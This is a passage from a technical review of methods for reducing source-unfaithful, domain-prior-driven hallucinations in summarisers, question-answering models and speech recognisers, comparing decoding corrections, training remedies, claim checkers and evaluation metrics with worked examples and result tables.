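In the terms used above, τ is the weight on the evidence. At τ = 0 the model ignores the passage, at τ = 1 it decodes as usual, and CAD at α = 1 has τ = 2. The methods compare the predictions with and without the passage, but differ in the signal that sets τ. CPMI's entropy threshold was instead based on the uncertainty of a single prediction.

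AdaCAD uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two predictions are identical and 1 when they share no tokens. It sets τ to 1 plus the divergence, so the correction is strong only where the passage changes the prediction a lot.

*No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (Tao and Agrawal, 2026) introduces NWCAD, a method that chooses between whole predictions. If the divergence is at most 0.3 and the top token without the passage leads the next by at least 0.30, NWCAD uses the prediction made without the passage. Otherwise, it uses the prediction made with the passage if that prediction's top token leads by at least 0.05. A CAD-style correction handles the remaining cases, which were 1–2% of tokens.

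Jiang and colleagues' Adaptive Regime Routing (ARR) compares the probability of the top token in each prediction. If the top token is more probable with the passage, τ is 1 plus the divergence. Otherwise, τ is 1 minus the divergence, which moves the model back towards its prior.

The next table applies each rule to the two invented questions, treating all tokens other than the two competing answers as one.

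| Method | τ, counterfactual | Chosen answer | τ, ordinary | Chosen answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1 | Memorised | 1 | Correct |
| CAD, α = 1 | 2 | Passage's | 2 | Rare and wrong |
| AdaCAD | 1.14 | Passage's | 1.04 | Correct |
| NWCAD | 0 | Memorised | 0 | Correct |
| ARR | 0.86 | Memorised | 0.96 | Correct |

AdaCAD gets both right, though the first only narrowly. NWCAD and ARR keep the memorised answer because the model is more confident without the passage than with it. Both methods treat that confidence as a reason to trust the prior, but a model that gives its prior too much weight will also be confident without the passage.

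In Wang and colleagues' experiment, AdaCAD kept most of the accuracy where passage and memory agreed (86.4%, against 88.2% without correction) but reached only 62.8% on NQ-Swap, far below CAD's 79.6%. The highest strength it used in an answer averaged 0.45 on NQ-Swap, only modestly above the 0.28 on agreeing passages, which needed no correction. AdaCAD also corrects least when a model almost ignores its source, which is when correction is most needed. The predictions with and without the source are then nearly identical, so the divergence between them is close to zero and the correction is weak. A larger α helps little, since there is hardly any difference between the predictions to enlarge.

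Tao and Agrawal designed NWCAD for a different problem, passages that turn a model's correct answer into a wrong one. In one example, the model correctly answered without a passage that the United States normalised relations with China on January 1, 1979, but it answered 1978 when given a passage that mentioned a 1978 announcement. Raising the divergence threshold gives more protection against such passages but makes less use of helpful ones. With only the first part of the gate in place, raising it from 0.1 to 0.5 increased the share of correct answers that stayed correct despite misleading passages from 79% to 94%, but reduced the share of wrong answers that helpful passages corrected from 90% to 45%. Tao and Agrawal chose 0.3 using the same test questions, so their results on those questions are probably somewhat optimistic. When Lee, Park and Lim tested NWCAD on their benchmarks, it improved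 on no correction by only 0.3 points on counterfactual passages and 0.1 on ordinary ones.

To test ARR, Jiang and colleagues built TriState-Bench, which first checks each model's memory and then sorts the questions into three groups of 400. In "correction", the passage is right and the model's memory is wrong. In "resistance", the reverse is true, and in "agreement", both are right. The table gives the percentage of exact matches for Llama 3 8B.

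| Method | Correction | Resistance | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 59.5 | 4.5 | 64.8 |
| CAD, α = 1 | 21.8 | 0.8 | 21.3 |
| AdaCAD | 51.5 | 3.3 | 48.5 |
| ARR | 75.0 | 33.3 | 76.8 |

The resistance score measures the opposite of faithfulness. If a passage names Lyon as the capital of France, the benchmark counts "Paris" as correct. That suits a system that answers questions from unreliable web pages, but a summary of the passage should say Lyon. In the correction group, where the passage was right, ARR scored 2 to 4 points lower than no correction for the other three models in the main comparison. Only the correction and agreement scores are relevant to a system meant to follow its source, and including resistance also raises any average over the three.

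### Looking for support in the source

The methods so far use probabilities to infer whether an answer needs correcting. For short answers, a system can instead check whether the answer appears in the passage. In the Accept-or-Repair procedure (Lee, Lee and colleagues, *Accept or Repair*, 2026), the model first answers normally, and the system keeps the answer if its words appear together in the passage. Otherwise, the system tries up to two corrected answers. It rejects a correction if it repeats the answer the model gives without the passage and the passage favours a different one.

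This removes most of the conflict between the two groups, because CAD's losses come from answers that needed no correction. On ordinary passages, CAD's changes to answers that were already in the passage lowered the average score by 3.4 points, while its changes to the rest raised it by 1.3. The losses were larger when the model gave the answer a high probability without the passage, as in the invented example. Accept-or-Repair made only 4 of 24,639 correct answers wrong on ordinary passages.

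The next table compares the methods on the same six models and five benchmarks. Compute is the number of tokens the model processes, relative to no correction.

| Method | What decides the correction | Counterfactual | Ordinary | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAD | Fixed strength | +7.8 | −2.1 | 1.18 |
| AdaCAD | Divergence | +3.2 | +0.1 | 1.18 |
| NWCAD | Divergence and confidence | +0.3 | +0.1 | 1.18 |
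| FCD | Two fixed strengths | +7.2 | +0.8 | 3.1 |
| Accept-or-Repair | Whether the answer is in the passage | +12.5 | +2.3 | 1.71 |

This check works unusually well on NQ-Swap. The dataset replaces the memorised answer in the passage, so a simple word search for that answer usually finds nothing. Real passages often mention both the right answer and a tempting wrong one, and the search would find either. The check is also harder to apply to summaries, where it would flag "warning" in the Scottish example but also every correct paraphrase.

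Like BLooP, *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) raises the scores of tokens found in the source as the model writes, but it works with single tokens instead of word pairs. The simplest version gives every such token the same bonus. A second version sets the bonus from the divergence between the model's predictions with and without the source, measured once per text. A third distributes that bonus according to the model's attention to each source word and the word's similarity in meaning to the rest of the source.

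The third version did best when the passage and the model's memory agreed. With Llama 3 8B, it answered 73.4% of these questions correctly, compared with 66.8% for CAD. On NQ-Swap, where the passage contradicts memory, it reached only 32.4%, against 58.5% for CAD and 86.5% for AdaCAD. Three annotators rated 100 news summaries and 100 answers for faithfulness, giving it 4.31 out of 5, ahead of AdaCAD (4.03) and CAD (3.82). The main results don't include an uncorrected model, so we can compare the methods but can't tell how much any of them helps. For domain priors, the weakness on NQ-Swap matters more than the ratings, because a bonus for words in the article doesn't lower a strong expectation of the typical word, which also gets the bonus if it appears anywhere in the article.

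### From memorised facts to domain priors

The same arithmetic applies with a source that is unusual for its topic in place of the counterfactual passage, and a typical source in place of the ordinary one. A correction strong enough to remove an invented "warning" could also remove a real one, because the topic of economic news makes the model more likely to generate a warning whether or not the article contains one.

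The measured strengths carry over less well to domain priors, because a memorised fact usually favours one name at one point in a short answer, whereas a domain prior slightly favours many ordinary words throughout a summary. The best evidence on longer text comes from the topic-focused summaries of meetings and interviews described earlier. For topics that the text barely covered, Wang and colleagues report that CAD raised Llama 3 70B's AlignScore from 61.2 to 73.6, and AdaCAD raised it to 75.8. They had to give AdaCAD a minimum strength of 0.3 because the divergence was low at the start of a text. In Tao and Agrawal's tests on summaries of this kind, NWCAD scored 2 to 4 points above no correction in three models. These results suggest that the choice of method matters less for such summaries than on NQ-Swap, though AlignScore can't show whether the improvement came from removing words typical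 of the domain.

The reference prompt is a bigger obstacle. CAD's reference prompt leaves out both the topic and the evidence, and FCD's usually contains a passage on a different topic, so either correction can strengthen the domain prior.

In the invented example of the Scottish article, "warning" had a probability of 0.30 and "successful" 0.20. Suppose the reference is an article about football, which gives both words a probability of 0.01. At α = 1, the scores correspond to 0.30² / 0.01 = 9 for "warning" and 0.20² / 0.01 = 4 for "successful", so the correction raises the ratio of "warning" to "successful" from 1.5 to 2.25. Now suppose the reference is a different article about the economy, which gives "warning" 0.40 and "successful" 0.02, the same as the topic alone did. The results are 0.23 and 2.0, so "successful" becomes about 9 times as likely as "warning".

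A same-topic reference shares the article's topic but not its evidence, so correcting against it strengthens only the effect of the evidence. The difference between a word's log-probabilities under the same-topic and off-topic references measures the effect of the topic. That effect can account for nearly all of the support the article seems to give a word, as with "effusion" in the chest X-ray example.

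The same-topic article should have the same format and roughly the same length as the real one, but it must not report the same event, or the correction will penalise facts that belong in the summary. Averaging the word probabilities over several such articles gives a better estimate of the domain prior, because any one article has its own details. One article may be enough for short answers, since replacing FCD's reference passage with another changed its average score by less than 0.1 points.

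The closest existing comparison favours an off-topic reference. *Enhancing Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models through Contrastive Decoding* (2024) compared reference passages chosen at random, a fixed passage without useful information, that fixed passage with its words shuffled, and the passage least similar to the real one. The least similar passage gave Llama 2 70B its best results. But the task was answering factual questions, where a similar passage may contain the answer, and the experiment did not count words typical of a topic. A tester could settle the question for summaries by running a same-topic and an off-topic reference at the same strength on the same articles, and counting the unsupported words typical of the topic.

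### A tuning procedure

Lee, Park and Lim chose each method's strength by averaging its gains on the two kinds of passage, using 200 development examples per benchmark. For CAD, strengths of 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2 had average gains of 1.81, 2.67, 2.66 and −0.49 points. They used 1 because it nearly tied with 0.5 and Shi and colleagues had recommended it for conflicting passages. At this strength, CAD loses 2.1 points on ordinary passages, which the average doesn't show.

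An average is also only appropriate if both kinds of source are equally common. If a share w of the sources contradict the model's expectation, CAD's expected gain is 7.8w − 2.1(1 − w), which is positive only if w is above 21%. Most articles on a topic are presumably fairly typical of it, so the share of contradicting sources a summariser sees could easily be lower than 21%.

The following procedure, which adapts theirs to a summariser, keeps the groups separate.

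1. Collect 200 articles that say what is typical of their topic, and write an unusual version of each by changing one statement, as with "warning" and "tribute". Set aside a second collection of at least the same size for the final test.
2. Choose a same-topic reference article for each, and check that it covers a different event.
3. Decide in advance how many correct summaries of typical articles the correction may break. With 200 articles, a limit much below 1.5% is impossible to verify.
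4. Summarise both versions at strengths of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2, with the same random seeds. The run at 0 is the comparison.
5. For each group and strength, count the wrong summaries that the correction repaired and the right ones that it broke. Record summary length and omissions too, so that truncated or rambling output is visible.
6. Among the strengths within the limit, choose the one with the largest net gain on unusual articles. If none is within it, leave the model uncorrected.
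7. Run the chosen strength once on the second collection, and report both groups with their margins of error.

Each new model or language needs its own tuning, as M3ID's opposite effects in Greek and Arabic suggest.

The amount of extra computation depends mainly on the length of the reference prompt. Suppose an article has 1,000 tokens, and the instruction and summary together have 100. Without correction, the model processes 1,100 tokens. CAD adds a second run of 100 tokens without the article, which raises the total by about 9%. Using a same-topic article of equal length in the reference prompt doubles the total, and using three such articles quadruples it. If every article on a topic uses the same reference article, the model can process that reference prompt once and store the result, which removes most of the extra computation.

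Without such storage, tuning with one reference article takes 400 uncorrected summaries and 1,600 corrected ones. Each corrected summary takes twice the computation of an ordinary one, so the total is equivalent to 3,600 ordinary summaries, or 10,800 with three random seeds. Checking the summaries will probably take more work than producing them, but a checker can skip any that are identical to the summary at strength 0.

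## Changing the training, the instructions or the system

The corrections described so far need the probability of each answer or token, but many services return only text. Users of such a service can still change the instructions or check the output afterwards. People who run the model can also retrain it, which is worth the effort when the same fault recurs across thousands of documents. Speech recognition has two further remedies, which change token scores using either the audio or text from another domain.

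| Remedy | Access needed | Data needed | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum risk training | Model weights | Sources with reference outputs | Several sampled outputs per training example |
| Preference training | Model weights | Sources and an error detector | Revision and training, then nothing in use |
| Instructions | Text only | None | A few more tokens per request |
| Checking claims | Text only | The source, and sometimes a medical vocabulary | At least one extra pass per output |
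| Acoustic reranking | Token probabilities and attention weights | None | One small extra calculation per token |
| Internal language model estimation | The recogniser's internals | Text from the new domain and some transcribed speech | Two extra predictions per token |

### Scoring whole translations

The medical translation system that wrote about renal impairment had learned to predict one word at a time, always after the correct preceding words. In use, it has to continue from its own words, so one wrong start can lead it into a fluent but unrelated sentence. Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, tried to reduce this with minimum risk training. The system samples four translations of each training sentence, and training lowers their expected loss:

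risk = Σ p(translation | source) × (1 − BLEU)

This moves probability away from translations that share few words with the reference.

Researchers trained translation systems on medical texts and tested them on law, software, the Koran and subtitles. Before minimum risk training, 33–35% of translations in the unfamiliar domains were at least partly fluent but unrelated to the source, compared with 1–2% of medical translations. The training lowered the rate from 33% to 26% in one version of the system and from 35% to 29% in another. Before the training, a Koran verse about not listening to those who deny the truth was translated as "Do not drive or use machines". Afterwards it became "Do not apply to dleugner", which is also wrong, but a reader can see that something has failed.

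Wang and Sennrich also came close to measuring the domain prior. They compared the probability of each word in the correct translation with that of each word in an unrelated medical sentence of the same length. After the first few words, the original system gave the two about the same probability, so the source had little influence on the rest of the sentence. Minimum risk training tended to make the later words of both sentences more probable, but it raised those of the correct translation more. This increased the source's influence relative to the prior without making medical sentences less expected.

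Reducing the beam search from four partial translations to one, which requires no retraining, cut unrelated translations nearly as much as minimum risk training did. In the better version of the system, their share fell from 33% to 27%, but BLEU also fell by 0.6 points. Minimum risk training raised BLEU by 0.8 points, so it is the better choice when there are plenty of reference translations and quality matters too.

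### Turning detected errors into training data

Reference outputs can teach a model to invent details. In *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026) studied how models turn hospital notes into the plain-language summaries that patients receive on discharge. When they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on summaries written by clinicians, its errors nearly doubled. The clinicians had probably used information from outside the note, so the model learned to include details that its source lacked, much as BART did from BBC summaries.

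Their alternative makes its own training data from the model's mistakes:

1. The model summarises a note.
2. A detector marks doubtful passages. One detector, MedCAT, matches the medical concepts in the summary against those in the note. The other is a language model with written guidelines for finding errors.
3. The model revises the marked passages, with the note in front of it.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the detector finds nothing or the process reaches a fixed limit.
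5. The first draft and the revision become a pair, with the revision as the preferred answer.
6. Direct preference optimisation trains the model on many such pairs.

For each pair, the last step increases

log [p(revision) / p₀(revision)] − log [p(draft) / p₀(draft)]

where p is the probability under the model in training, given the note, and p₀ is the probability under a frozen copy of the original. The model therefore learns to prefer the revision more strongly than it did at the start. Once trained, it writes a single draft, with no detector and no extra cost.

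Clinicians who didn't know which method had produced each summary counted the errors.

| Method | Unsupported | Contradicted by the note | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt alone | 21 | 8 | 29 |
| Fine-tuning on clinicians' summaries | 50 | 7 | 57 |
| Revision without a detector | 29 | 2 | 31 |
| Revision with the language-model detector | 17 | 5 | 22 |
| Preference training with MedCAT | 7 | 8 | 15 |

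Preference training removed two-thirds of the unsupported statements but none of the contradictions. The clinicians' average rating for relevance rose from 3.23 to 3.90 out of 5, so the model did not simply leave out important content. The quality ratings look like averages of 40 scores, two for each of 20 summaries. With so few summaries, chance could explain the fall from 29 to 22, and the fall from 29 to 15 is only moderately strong evidence. One clinician counted the errors of two smaller models. Errors fell from 26 to 13 in Llama 3.2 3B, but only from 15 to 13 in Gemma 3 4B.

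We would expect a weaker domain prior to produce fewer unsupported statements, but Seethakantha and colleagues did not measure the prior. If the detector often removes an invented "follow-up appointment with your cardiologist", the model could learn to check whether the note mentions one, or simply to avoid the phrase. Both would lower the error count, but avoiding the phrase would replace one prior with another and cause omissions whenever the appointment was real. Running the model without a note before and after training would show whether the phrase had become less probable. Testing it on notes that do mention the appointment would show whether it still reports it.

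The pairs also differ in more than their errors, because the revision prompt includes an instruction to add missing information. A detector's mistakes enter the training data too, so if it flags an unusual but genuine finding, the model learns to prefer a summary that omits the finding. Preference training suits an organisation that controls the model's weights, handles many similar documents and has already checked its detector on unusual cases. It needs no human labels, and it can start from a finished model, unlike methods such as FactPEG that change a summariser's pretraining.

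### What instructions achieve

The row for revision without a detector is the most direct evidence here on instructions. The prompt told the model to treat the note as authoritative, to prefer the note's terms, and not to invent or infer diagnoses or medications. Contradictions fell from 8 to 2, but unsupported statements rose from 21 to 29, including an increase in unsupported medications from 1 to 6. The prompt also told the model to check for missing medications and procedures, which may have encouraged it to add some. An instruction to be complete can work against an instruction to be faithful, so it is better to test them separately.

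*AgenticSum* (Piya and Beheshti, 2026) came closest to telling a model to ignore domain knowledge. The system shortens a clinical note, drafts a summary, checks it for unsupported sentences and rewrites them until further rounds change little. Only the checker receives the instruction, which forbids using clinical knowledge or common sense and adds "DO NOT validate based on plausibility, typicality, or tone". The checker must also justify its verdict with direct references to the note.

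In one example, the note described a mass in the head and an enlarged lymph node, with a benign tumour possible and pathology results pending. The draft described the node as "metastatic involvement". The checker flagged this because the note did not mention it. Such a finding would be typical in this kind of case, so a checker that judged by plausibility might have let it pass.

Twenty-three people rated the severity of hallucinations in draft and revised summaries from 1 to 5. The average fell from 3.74 to 1.91 for a psychiatric note, from 3.91 to 2.09 for a heart and lung note, and from 4.13 to 1.96 for a cancer note. But they rated summaries of only these three notes, and all the drafts contained hallucinations, so the ratings exaggerate the benefit for ordinary notes. When a language model rated summaries from two larger collections, the system's summaries scored 1.88 and 2.08, compared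 with 2.11 and 2.20 for those from plain Llama 3.2 3B.

None of these results shows the effect of the instruction alone. Piya and Beheshti added the parts of the system to a plain language model one at a time, but they did not run the checker without its ban on clinical knowledge, and they measured the effect of each addition by similarity to reference summaries. The first stage ranks sentences by the average of their attention weights, summed over each token's row. The weights in a row add up to 1, so the published formula gives every sentence the same score. Unless the program does something different, the choice of sentences to keep is arbitrary. The rewriting stage receives only the shortened note, so it can't restore a fact from a sentence that the first stage dropped.

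The strict rule rejects anything that requires inference. Maynez and colleagues don't count a statement as a hallucination if a reader could infer it from the source, so a checker with this prompt will flag some acceptable paraphrases.

Repeating part of the source is another option that takes little effort. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Zero-Shot Scientific Summarisation*, Jaaouine and King (2025) had six models summarise the abstracts of eight papers on yeast using seven prompts, producing 336 summaries. They scored each summary by its similarity to the abstract, averaged over six measures.

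| Prompt | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| "Summarise:" and the abstract | 0.545 |
| A request for a concise abstract | 0.505 |
| A request for five named sections | 0.576 |
| Two key sentences repeated | 0.632 |
| Two random sentences repeated | 0.680 |

Repeating random sentences worked better than repeating key ones, so drawing attention to important content can't explain the gain. A simpler explanation is that repetition led the models to copy more. A summary identical to the abstract would get the highest possible score, and a concise one loses points for omissions. Nobody checked the summaries for unsupported claims, so the experiment doesn't establish that repetition reduces hallucination, let alone that it weakens a domain prior.

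Instructions are still the sensible first thing to try for anyone who can only send text to a model, because they take almost no effort. They will probably help only modestly, since replacing a passage affected models about 22 times as much as reversing the instruction to use it. A tester can isolate the effect of "do not use domain knowledge" by running the paired "warning" and "tribute" articles with and without that line and changing nothing else.

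### Checking claims after generation

A separate checker can examine the output of any model, including one behind a text-only service. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Healthcare LLMs with Granular Fact-Checking and Domain-Specific Adaptation* (Zeba, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2025) describes a checker that works without a generative language model. It breaks both the model's summary and the patient's record into small claims, each with an entity, an attribute, a value and a time (for example, a drug, its dosage, 50 mg daily and the day of discharge). It pairs each claim in the summary with the most similar claim in the record, then applies fixed rules. These compare numbers, the order of events and whether something happened. They also check for omissions and states that can't occur together.

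The checker recognised supported claims with a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.82 across 3,786 claims from 104 summaries. It caught 69.5% of unsupported claims, which is the more relevant figure for finding hallucinations. The published counts imply that about 944 claims were unsupported and that the checker passed 288 of them, or nearly three per summary. It also flagged about 502 supported claims, which made up 43% of its flags. Clinicians had helped to check the extracted claims beforehand, so a fully automatic version might do worse.

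One of the rules contains a domain prior, that certain diagnoses imply certain treatments, such as antibiotics for pneumonia. If a patient with viral pneumonia received no antibiotics, an accurate summary would break the rule. A person could dismiss that flag, but a program that revised the summary until it passed every rule might add the antibiotics. A checker for domain priors should compare the summary only with the record.

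Zeba and colleagues report that their system is less reliable for rare cancers, childhood metabolic disorders and transplant cases. A domain prior is likely to do the most harm in these cases, because the patient differs from the typical one. The checker also only flags claims and doesn't repair them, so it is most useful where an error would be serious and a person already reviews the text, as with discharge summaries. Even when it works perfectly, it doesn't change the summariser's prior.

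### Giving the sound a say

A speech recogniser can check words against the recording while it writes. Kuang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking for Training-Free Hallucination Mitigation in LLM-Based ASR*, designed a two-step rule for this. At each step, the recogniser keeps every token whose log-probability is within δ of the top token's:

log p(token) ≥ log p(top token) − δ

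It then picks the token that best fits the audio. To score the fit, it averages the internal representations of the audio, weighted by the model's attention to each part, and passes the result through the model's output layer.

At δ = 0.60, a token needs at least 55% of the top token's probability to qualify. Suppose the recogniser gives "fell" 0.50 and "held" 0.30. "Held" qualifies, so the sound can be used to choose between them. If "fell" has 0.60 instead, "held" has only half as much and is excluded, however clear the recording is. The rule can therefore correct errors only when the recogniser is unsure, a weakness it shares with an entropy threshold. But the limit is necessary, because word error rates on normal speech rose by more than 600 percentage points when Kuang and colleagues used the sound to choose from the whole vocabulary.

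They tested four recognisers on 8,800 cases in which the systems had translated speech instead of transcribing it, obeyed an instruction or failed in a similarly drastic way. According to an automatic detector, the rule removed 39–57% of these failures, depending on the recogniser. The detector counted 3,997 cases as fixed, but a comparison with the correct transcripts showed that only 28.8% of these had become faithful transcripts. Another 52.0% had become ordinary recognition errors, and the rest were still hallucinations. Only about 13% of the original 8,800 failures ended as faithful transcripts. On normal speech, error rates changed by less than 0.2 percentage points.

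None of the failures involved replacing a spoken word with one more typical of the topic, so the results provide little evidence about domain priors. The method is worth trying when a recogniser ignores its audio and the user can read its attention weights but can't retrain it. A bigger change is to choose a system that separates recognition from language modelling, such as the traditional pipeline that handled random letters well.

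### Exchanging one domain prior for another

Sometimes the trouble is that the prior belongs to the wrong domain. A recogniser trained on phone messages and voice searches has learned what people say in those settings, and it carries that expectation into a radiology department. Meng, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2020), in *Internal Language Model Estimation for Domain-Adaptive End-to-End Speech Recognition*, introduced a way to subtract the old prior and add a new one:

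score = log p(words | audio) + λ_T log p_new(words) − λ_I log p_internal(words)

The first term is the recogniser's ordinary prediction. The second comes from a separate language model trained on text from the new domain. The third is the recogniser's own prior, estimated from what it still predicts when its internal representation of the sound is set to zero. The weights λ_T and λ_I set how much of each prior to add or remove.

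The formula follows from Bayes' theorem. Apart from a constant, the recogniser's log-probability is the evidence from the sound plus its internal prior. If words sound the same in both domains, subtracting the internal prior leaves only the evidence from the sound, and adding the new prior gives the right prediction for the new domain. With exact estimates, both weights would be 1.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a radiologist says "effusion" but the recogniser favours "infusion" by 3 to 1. Its internal prior favours "infusion" by 50 to 1, so the sound must favour "effusion" by about 17 to 1. Radiology text favours "effusion" by 20 to 1. Adding this new prior at a weight of 0.12, without subtracting the internal one, leaves "infusion" ahead by 2.1 to 1. Adding the new prior at λ_T = 0.30 and subtracting the internal one at λ_I = 0.14 puts "effusion" ahead by 1.4 to 1. Meng and colleagues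 found these weights best for one of their recognisers on audiobooks.

That recogniser was trained on 30,000 hours of speech from Microsoft services. The table gives its word error rates. For the audiobooks, the new language model was trained on about 820 million words of text. For dictation and meetings, which resembled the recogniser's training speech, it was trained on two billion words from many domains.

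| Test | Recogniser alone | New prior added | Old prior also subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks, clearer speech | 8.97% | 7.53% | 6.36% |
| Audiobooks, harder speech | 20.23% | 18.88% | 17.01% |
| Dictation | 16.16% | 15.77% | 14.70% |
| Meetings | 20.64% | 20.47% | 19.97% |

The subtraction helped in every test, and most on audiobooks, which didn't match the training domain. This is more direct evidence about domain priors than the clinical studies, because the method removes an explicit estimate of such a prior. But the error rate includes every kind of mistake, and the subtraction also allowed a larger weight on the new prior. Counting only the errors in which a word typical of messages replaced one typical of books would isolate the effect.

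The estimate of the old prior is also rough. Perplexity expresses a model's uncertainty about the next token as a number of equally likely options, so lower is better. The internal prior had a perplexity of 99, compared with 30 for a language model trained on the same transcripts. In a second recogniser, whose design mixes sound and language more closely, the internal prior's perplexity was 797. Recognisers are never trained on this kind of artificial silence, which may be why the best weights were so far below 1. Tsunoo, Kashiwagi and colleagues (2022), in *Residual Language Model for End-to-end Speech Recognition*, make the same criticism and instead train one model to represent the difference between the two priors. Meng, Kanda and colleagues (2021), in *Internal Language Model Training for Domain-Adaptive End-to-End Speech Recognition*, train the recogniser so that its internal prior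 is easier to remove.

Newer recognisers built on a large language model can be adapted to a new domain by fine-tuning the language model on text alone. According to *Text-only adaptation in LLM-based ASR through text denoising* (2026), this often damages the link between speech and text that the recogniser has learned, and makes it less accurate. The paper's method trains the language model to restore text from corrupted input that imitates what it receives from the audio. *Refining Pseudo-Audio Prompts with Speech-Text Alignment for Text-Only Domain Adaptation* (2026) describes two other ways to make up for the missing audio, using either synthetic speech or imitation audio inputs made from text.

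All these methods suit someone with plenty of text from the new domain and little transcribed speech. Internal language model estimation still needs some transcribed speech to tune its weights. Meng and colleagues used recordings of about 50,000 words for each set of audiobooks. Adaptation also gives the recogniser a strong new prior. A radiology model that now gets "effusion" right may write it even when the speaker clearly says "infusion", so the adapted system needs the word-swap test in its new domain.

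## Judging whether a correction worked

A successful correction makes a model add fewer unsupported words that are typical of the topic, while keeping those words where the source supports them and leaving the output useful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "warning" appears in 24% of summaries of articles without a warning and in 90% of summaries of articles about one. If a correction lowers these figures to 6% and 88%, it worked. If it lowers them to 6% and 40%, the model now omits the word from most summaries of articles about a warning. Someone who counted only invented warnings couldn't tell these results apart. Usefulness needs a separate measure, because a model that answered every request with "This article is about the economy" would invent no warnings.

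### What the automatic scores measure

Published tests of corrections rely heavily on automatic scores, and each one covers only part of this.

| Score | Compares the summary with | What it computes |
|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | The article | A trained model's estimate of how well sections of the article support the summary |
| FactCC | The article | How often a trained classifier labels the summary consistent with the article |
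| FACTScore | The article | A similar score, based on a detector that labels single tokens as supported or not |
| BARTScore | The article | How probable the BART model finds the summary, given the article |
| ROUGE-L | A reference summary | The longest series of words that both contain in the same order |

Chae and colleagues show how misleading a single score can be. They scored one random sentence from each article as if it were the summary. They also scored FactPEG, a summariser trained using measures of factual consistency. The table compares both with ordinary beam search and with domain-conditional PMI, which subtracts a prior based on three keywords.

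| Summary | AlignScore | BARTScore | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sentence from the article | 97.64 | −2.66 | 11.09 |
| FactPEG | 68.70 | −1.92 | 34.36 |
| Domain-conditional PMI | 60.78 | −1.80 | 35.81 |
| Beam search | 60.02 | −1.80 | 35.90 |

A random sentence copied from the article rightly gets a high AlignScore, because the article supports it, but it isn't a summary. Replacing only 2% of the beam-search summaries with such sentences would raise the average AlignScore by 0.75 points, about as much as domain-conditional PMI did. But it would lower ROUGE-L by 0.50 points, while domain-conditional PMI lowered it by 0.09, so domain-conditional PMI did better than occasional copying would have.

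FactPEG passes the same check. Copying enough random sentences to match its AlignScore would lower ROUGE-L by 5.7 points, while FactPEG scored only 1.5 points below beam search. Chae and colleagues nevertheless argue that its training damaged its ability to summarise. In their example, FactPEG summarised an article about a fall in the price of Bitcoin after a developer called it a failure as "The crypto-currency, Bitcoin.", which is not false but is uninformative. We can't tell from one example how often this happens, but the ROUGE-L score suggests that most of its summaries were more informative.

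ROUGE-L is a poor measure of usefulness on XSum because many of the BBC's reference summaries contain details that the articles lack. A correction that rightly removes such details from a model's summaries can lower their ROUGE-L scores.

Two measures of faithfulness can also give conflicting results. Van der Poel and colleagues reported these scores for CPMI, which subtracts a general prior when the model is uncertain.

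| Summariser | FACTScore, beam search | FACTScore, CPMI | FactCC, beam search | FactCC, CPMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 0.155 | 0.167 | 0.221 | 0.193 |
| BART | 0.126 | 0.128 | 0.232 | 0.227 |

The correction improved both summarisers' FACTScore results but worsened their FactCC results. The two metrics also disagree about which summariser is more faithful without the correction. Van der Poel and colleagues trust FACTScore more because its detector was trained on XSum, whereas FactCC's classifier was trained only on CNN/Daily Mail. That is a sensible reason, but a detector trained on XSum may also have learned which details BBC summaries usually contain, and could miss those details when the summariser adds them without support. They did not ask people to rate the summaries, which might have settled the question. When Chae and colleagues ran CPMI on BART, FactCC rose slightly,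 from 21.43 to 21.53 out of 100. FactCC therefore moved in opposite directions in two tests of the same method, so the changes are too small to support a conclusion.

Some detectors work without a source by sampling several answers to the same question and treating disagreement as a sign of error. They work poorly on errors caused by domain priors, because a prior pushes every answer in the same direction. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) usually sampled ten answers per question. On questions about synthetic financial texts, all the sampled answers had the same meaning in 99% of the cases where the model hallucinated. Greater agreement among answers after a correction is therefore not evidence that the correction worked.

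### What counts as supported

Every measure of faithfulness depends on what counts as support, and in medicine people disagree about this. Many doctors write SOAP notes, which record what the patient reports (subjective), what the doctor finds (objective), an assessment and a plan. Several companies sell AI scribes, which draft such notes from a consultation.

Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Literal Summarization*, argue that literal matching penalises a scribe for writing good notes. A good scribe changes "after I eat" to "postprandial", replaces brand names with generic ones and infers diagnoses that nobody stated. If developers treat all of these changes as hallucinations, they may train models to leave out reasoning that the next doctor needs.

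Vachhani and colleagues, who work for a vendor, had a model judge the claims in notes from 100 consultations. When they told it to reject anything not explicitly stated, the average hallucination rate was 35.2%. When they told it to accept paraphrases and medically reasonable inferences, and gave it entries from medical reference works, the rate fell to 9.1%. Human annotators found a rate of 10.4%. The similar averages are weaker evidence than they look, because the model and the annotators could have rejected different claims. The researchers report no measure of agreement on individual claims.

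The opposing view treats any finding that nobody stated as an error, however plausible it is, because readers take a note as a record of what happened and can't tell an invented finding from an observed one. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, provide some of the best evidence for this view, although they endorse neither standard as correct. They tested three commercial scribes on 142 recorded or scripted consultations. In ten consultations whose transcripts show that no examination took place, two of the scribes reported examination findings. During one telephone call, the clinician said an examination would normally come next but wasn't possible, yet the note had a physical-examination section that described the patient's rash. Australia's medical regulator similarly treats a scribe as a medical device if it generates a diagnosis the clinician did not state, but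 not if it only transcribes.

The two views lead to different judgments about a consultation that Vachhani and colleagues print in full. A man has had burning pain in his upper stomach for three weeks, mostly after meals and at night. He has taken ibuprofen almost daily for six months, not always with food, and his father had ulcers. The doctor stops the ibuprofen, prescribes a drug to protect the stomach lining and orders a test for a bacterium that can cause ulcers, but never names a diagnosis. The assessment in the scribe's note begins "Peptic ulcer disease".

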